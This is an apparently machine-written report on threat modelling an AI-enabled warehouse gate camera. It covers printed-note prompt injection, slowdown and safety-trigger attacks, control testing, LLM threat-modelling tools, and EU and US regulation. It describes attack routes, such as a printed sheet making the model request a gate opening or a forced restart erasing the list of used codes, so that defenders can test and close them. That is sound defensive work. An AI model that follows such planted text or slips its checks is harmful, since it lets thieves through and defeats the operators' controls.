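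Attackers can also make the model too slow to be useful, for example by filling its view with text that leads it to produce a very long answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends strict limits on time and answer length. When the model approaches a limit, the device switches to a short answer or a smaller model. The study found that the first part of an answer often shows that it will take too long, so the device may be able to switch earlier. At the loading bay, a normal answer has about 20 tokens, so the camera could stop after 40 and call someone.

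Any device that stops when it detects danger gives attackers a way to stop it. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that repeatedly trigger a robot's safety behaviour until the robot is useless. A visitor who can't open the gate could still block the bay by leaving a suspicious notice in view of the camera. The warehouse therefore needs a way for an authorised worker to open the gate without relying on the camera. This override needs its own lock and a record of who used it.

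## How can a threat model be checked and kept up to date?

A threat model contains claims that may be false. The one for the loading bay includes the claims that the diagram matches the camera, that the attack tree contains every practical route to the gate, and that each control works. If the gate opened once without the action check's approval or a staff override, at least one of those claims would be wrong. The ranking of assets is harder to disprove, because everyone would expect a year to pass without a stolen signing key, whether or not the key deserved first place.

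### Testing one control at a time

Schneider calls an untested attack tree a hypothesis and proposes testing it with micro attack simulations, each of which probes one control at one point in the tree. The tester skips the earlier steps of the attack, tries to defeat the control, and then works out how the result affects every route that depends on defeating it.

Testing should start with the controls whose failure would matter most, such as the only control on a route or one that several routes share. On the printed-text route, the action check is the only control that doesn't depend on the model, so it should be among the first tested. An engineer could test it by sending it gate requests with no driver's code, with a used code and with a code for another bay.

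The model's warning to ignore written orders needs many more tests, because it works only some of the time. Suppose 15% of the test notes get past it. With n notes, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / n)

With 50 notes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a measured rate of 15% could mean a true rate anywhere from 5% to 25%. With 300 notes, the margin is about 4 points. The result applies only to notes like the ones in the test, and an attacker may think of a more effective one. Schneider also warns that automated scoring makes mistakes, so people should check a sample of the results.

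Schneider labels each point in the tree by its evidence: assumed, design-reviewed, lab-validated, end-to-end validated or regression-tested (tested across several versions). From the labels, a manager could see which of the camera's controls nobody has tried to defeat. However, the worked example is invented, and Schneider reports no results from real systems.

### Why controls that pass alone can fail together

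Testers should record which notes get past each filter, as well as how many, because a second filter adds little if it misses the same notes as the first. If 20 of 200 notes get past the first filter and 16 of those also get past the second, the second filter stops only 4 of the 20 that the first missed.

Controls can also undermine each other. Suppose the action check accepts each driver's code only once, and a separate timer restarts the camera whenever the model stops responding. If the check keeps its list of used codes in working memory, a restart erases the list and a used code will open the gate again. A visitor might trigger the restart by filling the camera's view with text. Testing each control alone would not reveal this, because the rest of the camera is running normally during each test.

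Schneider acknowledges that testing a control directly doesn't show whether an attacker can reach it, or how timing and stored data affect the result. For the most dangerous routes, he recommends a drill that covers the whole path.

### Testing a whole route on real hardware

To test the printed-text route, the warehouse could mount a spare camera above a real gate and have someone drive up with a sheet. Testers would record whether the model followed the printed text, whether it requested that the gate open, whether the action check blocked the request and whether the motor moved. They should repeat the test at night and with the network cable unplugged, since the camera has fewer checks available offline.

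Other attack routes need different tests. Testers can try to update the camera with firmware that has an invalid signature, then with a genuine but outdated version. They can rehearse the theft of the signing key on a camera that trusts a test key, so the real key is not at risk.

Drills are slow, so they produce few attempts. A drill that opens the gate proves that the route exists, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that it is closed. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

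### Learning from blocked actions

Once the cameras are in service, the action check's refusals show which disallowed actions people attempt or faults trigger. Each log entry should include the reason for the refusal, the pallet number and the camera frame. Several missing codes at one bay could result from an attack or a broken keypad, and the frames would help to show which. A refusal that nobody can explain may mean that a route is missing from the tree.

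An empty log may mean that nobody has attempted a forbidden opening, that the check is broken, or that attackers are avoiding it. Staff can test the check by attempting a forbidden opening once a month and confirming that it appears in the log. A separate counter on the motor can help detect openings that bypass the check. If the counter shows 412 openings, but the check approved 409 and staff used the override twice, one opening is unexplained.

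This comparison wouldn't reveal a false delivery added with a stolen credential, because the check would approve the opening. Warehouse staff would have to notice the missing pallet.

### How many threats do teams find?

Tests and logs help most with threats that somebody has already thought of. Finding the others depends on the analysts. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) found that most participants used no quality assurance on their threat models and relied on the skill of whoever made them.

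Experiments suggest this is risky. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked students to apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) used a home monitoring system with sensors and actuators, closer to the loading bay. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) studied two teams in industry.

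| Study | Teams | Correct threats per team | Wrong or unusable entries per team | Known threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | 10 student teams | 8 to 53 | 1 to 15 | 36% on average |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 22 student teams | 0 to 10 | 1 to 63 | Not measured |
| *Finding Security Threats That Matter* | 2 industrial teams | 12 and 13 | 15 and 0 | Not measured |

In the publishing study, about 81% of the threats that teams reported were correct, so missed threats were a much bigger problem than incorrect ones. The best team found 53 threats and missed two, while the weakest found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The 36% detection rate may also be too high, because the researchers counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's catalogue.

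Mbaka and Tuma's teams did worse, with about 40% of their entries correct on average. Some of the entries counted as wrong only lacked a description, including many of one team's 63. The study compared two ways of applying STRIDE, one that examines each element of the diagram and one that examines each interaction. Results varied far more between teams than between variants. The variants averaged 5.3 and 5.9 correct threats, while individual teams ranged from none to ten with either one.

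The industrial teams documented no incorrect threats, but 15 of one team's 27 entries were too vague to judge. Two teams are too few to show how professionals perform in general.

Having two teams analyse the camera separately gives a rough idea of what both have missed. If they work independently, the estimated total is:

threats found by A × threats found by B ÷ threats found by both

If one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones.

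### Are language models any better?

Several tools now draft threat models automatically, but their evaluations often don't check for threats the tools missed. *ThreatGPT* (Zisad, 2025) gave Google's Gemini more than 50 example threat models and demonstrated how it drafts new ones. *Auspex* (2025) surveyed security experts, who mostly agreed that the tool improved their work, but an expert can approve of every threat on a list without noticing that one is missing.

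In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses fixed rules based on STRIDE. They used a better test. They took two applications deliberately built with flaws and counted how many of those flaws each tool's threats covered.

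| Application | Microsoft's tool | ThreMoLIA |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud application, 7 flaws | 4 | 7 |
| Banking application, 63 flaws | 35 | 46 from the diagram alone, 58 after merging two runs with more documentation |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA runs covered all of them. This fits the earlier finding that STRIDE alone is weak on onboard models. But Adamov and colleagues didn't count false threats, so a tool could score well by listing every threat imaginable. The applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

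LLM-based tools do less well when compared with human analysts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists written by novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, and were worst at finding the threats that experts had identified. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three LLMs on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The LLMs found some plausible threats that weren't on the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

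The results don't necessarily conflict. A broad threat such as "someone could manipulate the assistant" may cover several known flaws but fail to match an expert's specific scenario. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. None of the studies used a device that moves anything. For the loading bay, a language model is worth using to produce a second list of threats that the team compares with its own. It costs far less than a second team, but its draft shouldn't replace the team's own analysis.

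### What should reopen the model

Even a good threat model goes out of date. Schneider recommends repeating the important tests after the AI model is updated, a tool is added or the AI model's instructions change. Changes outside the vendor's control can also make the threat model outdated.

| Event | Assumption it may break | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The old success rate for printed notes still applies | The note tests, using the exact file that will ship |
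| New sensor, such as a microphone | Strangers can influence only the image | The search for entry points |
| New tool or permission | The model can only look up a delivery or request the gate | Every route through the model or the credential |
| Disclosed chip flaw | The chip protects keys, memory or startup | Tests of every control that relies on the chip |
| Cheaper attack | The attack needs rare skills or equipment | The feasibility score, and any decision to accept the risk |

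A team is more likely to notice these events if it has written down its assumptions. Breier and Hou explain that under ISO/SAE 21434, a team that retains a risk because of an assumption must record its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which the team can then monitor. One claim for the camera might be that an expert with specialised equipment would need a month to extract its credential.

Suppose a researcher then publishes a flaw in the security chip and a tool that lets a proficient thief extract the key within a day using standard equipment. The illustrative score for the attack falls from 15 points to 4, so its feasibility rises from medium to high. A month later, the operator lets the camera's cloud account edit the delivery list for every bay, perhaps so that cameras can mark deliveries as complete.

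| Device credential | Before | After the chip flaw | After the new permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Medium (3) | High (4) | High (4) |
| Direct impact × feasibility | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Worst harm reachable across the fleet | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The chip flaw barely affects the fleet ranking. The credential still ranks fourth of the five assets when the team multiplies impact by feasibility, and joint last by reachable harm. The permission, which may look like routine administration, moves the credential up to joint second by reachable harm, because a thief could now add false deliveries anywhere.

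The chip flaw still needs a response because, of the four main controls, only the device-bound key applied to the stolen-credential route. The team has to check that the cloud account is restricted before relying on a low rank.

### What the law requires

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

If the vendor sells the camera in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act applies. As of October 2026, its reporting duties are in force, and most of its other requirements begin on 11 December 2027. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers will then have to document a cybersecurity risk assessment and make it part of the product's whole lifecycle. The vendor would therefore need to keep the threat model up to date after launch.

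The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover cameras already on sale. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
- A fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

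Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* says that awareness begins when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment. Compromise of the channel for security updates counts as a severe incident. A new flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the reporting duty by itself. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that exploitation by penetration testers doesn't count either, so the vendor can run its drills without reporting each successful exploit. The same article says the duty extends to cloud services designed by or for the manufacturer, which would probably include the one that holds the delivery list.

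The Act is less clear about onboard models. Its general requirements for confidentiality, integrity and protection from unauthorised access can reasonably cover the weights, but they don't mention prompt injection or misleading stickers. Koutidis and colleagues prepared a security product containing a language model, and found that STRIDE and two other standard methods didn't cover its AI-specific threats. They took those threats from a separate catalogue and linked them mainly to a requirement to minimise negative impact. In the Act, that requirement concerns the availability of services on other devices and networks, so it is a poor fit for a wrongly opened gate.

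It is also uncertain whether a vendor would have to report an attack in which a printed sheet opened a gate. A thief who used one would be exploiting a weakness without the owner's permission, which seems to meet the definition. But the vendor might never find out if the camera's log recorded only a normal opening.

#### Vehicles

For vehicles, UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current. In countries that apply the regulation, a new vehicle type can be approved only if its manufacturer has a cybersecurity management system. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a method for making the risk assessments. Neither document sets specific requirements for onboard AI models, but a manufacturer can list a model's weights as an asset.

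#### Medical devices

Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale, along with a list of software components. The FDA's guidance also recommends threat modelling. The playbook by MITRE and MDIC, which the FDA funded, says a threat model should explain the remaining threats and cover maintenance as well as design. It states that it isn't FDA guidance and that following it doesn't establish compliance. Its main example is an ankle monitor that sends readings to an algorithm in the cloud, so the example doesn't involve protecting a model on the device.

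In January 2025, the FDA named data poisoning, model theft and inputs that evade a model as threats in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. But the law doesn't explicitly require the list of a device's software components to include model weights, so a manufacturer could replace a model without changing any entry on the list.
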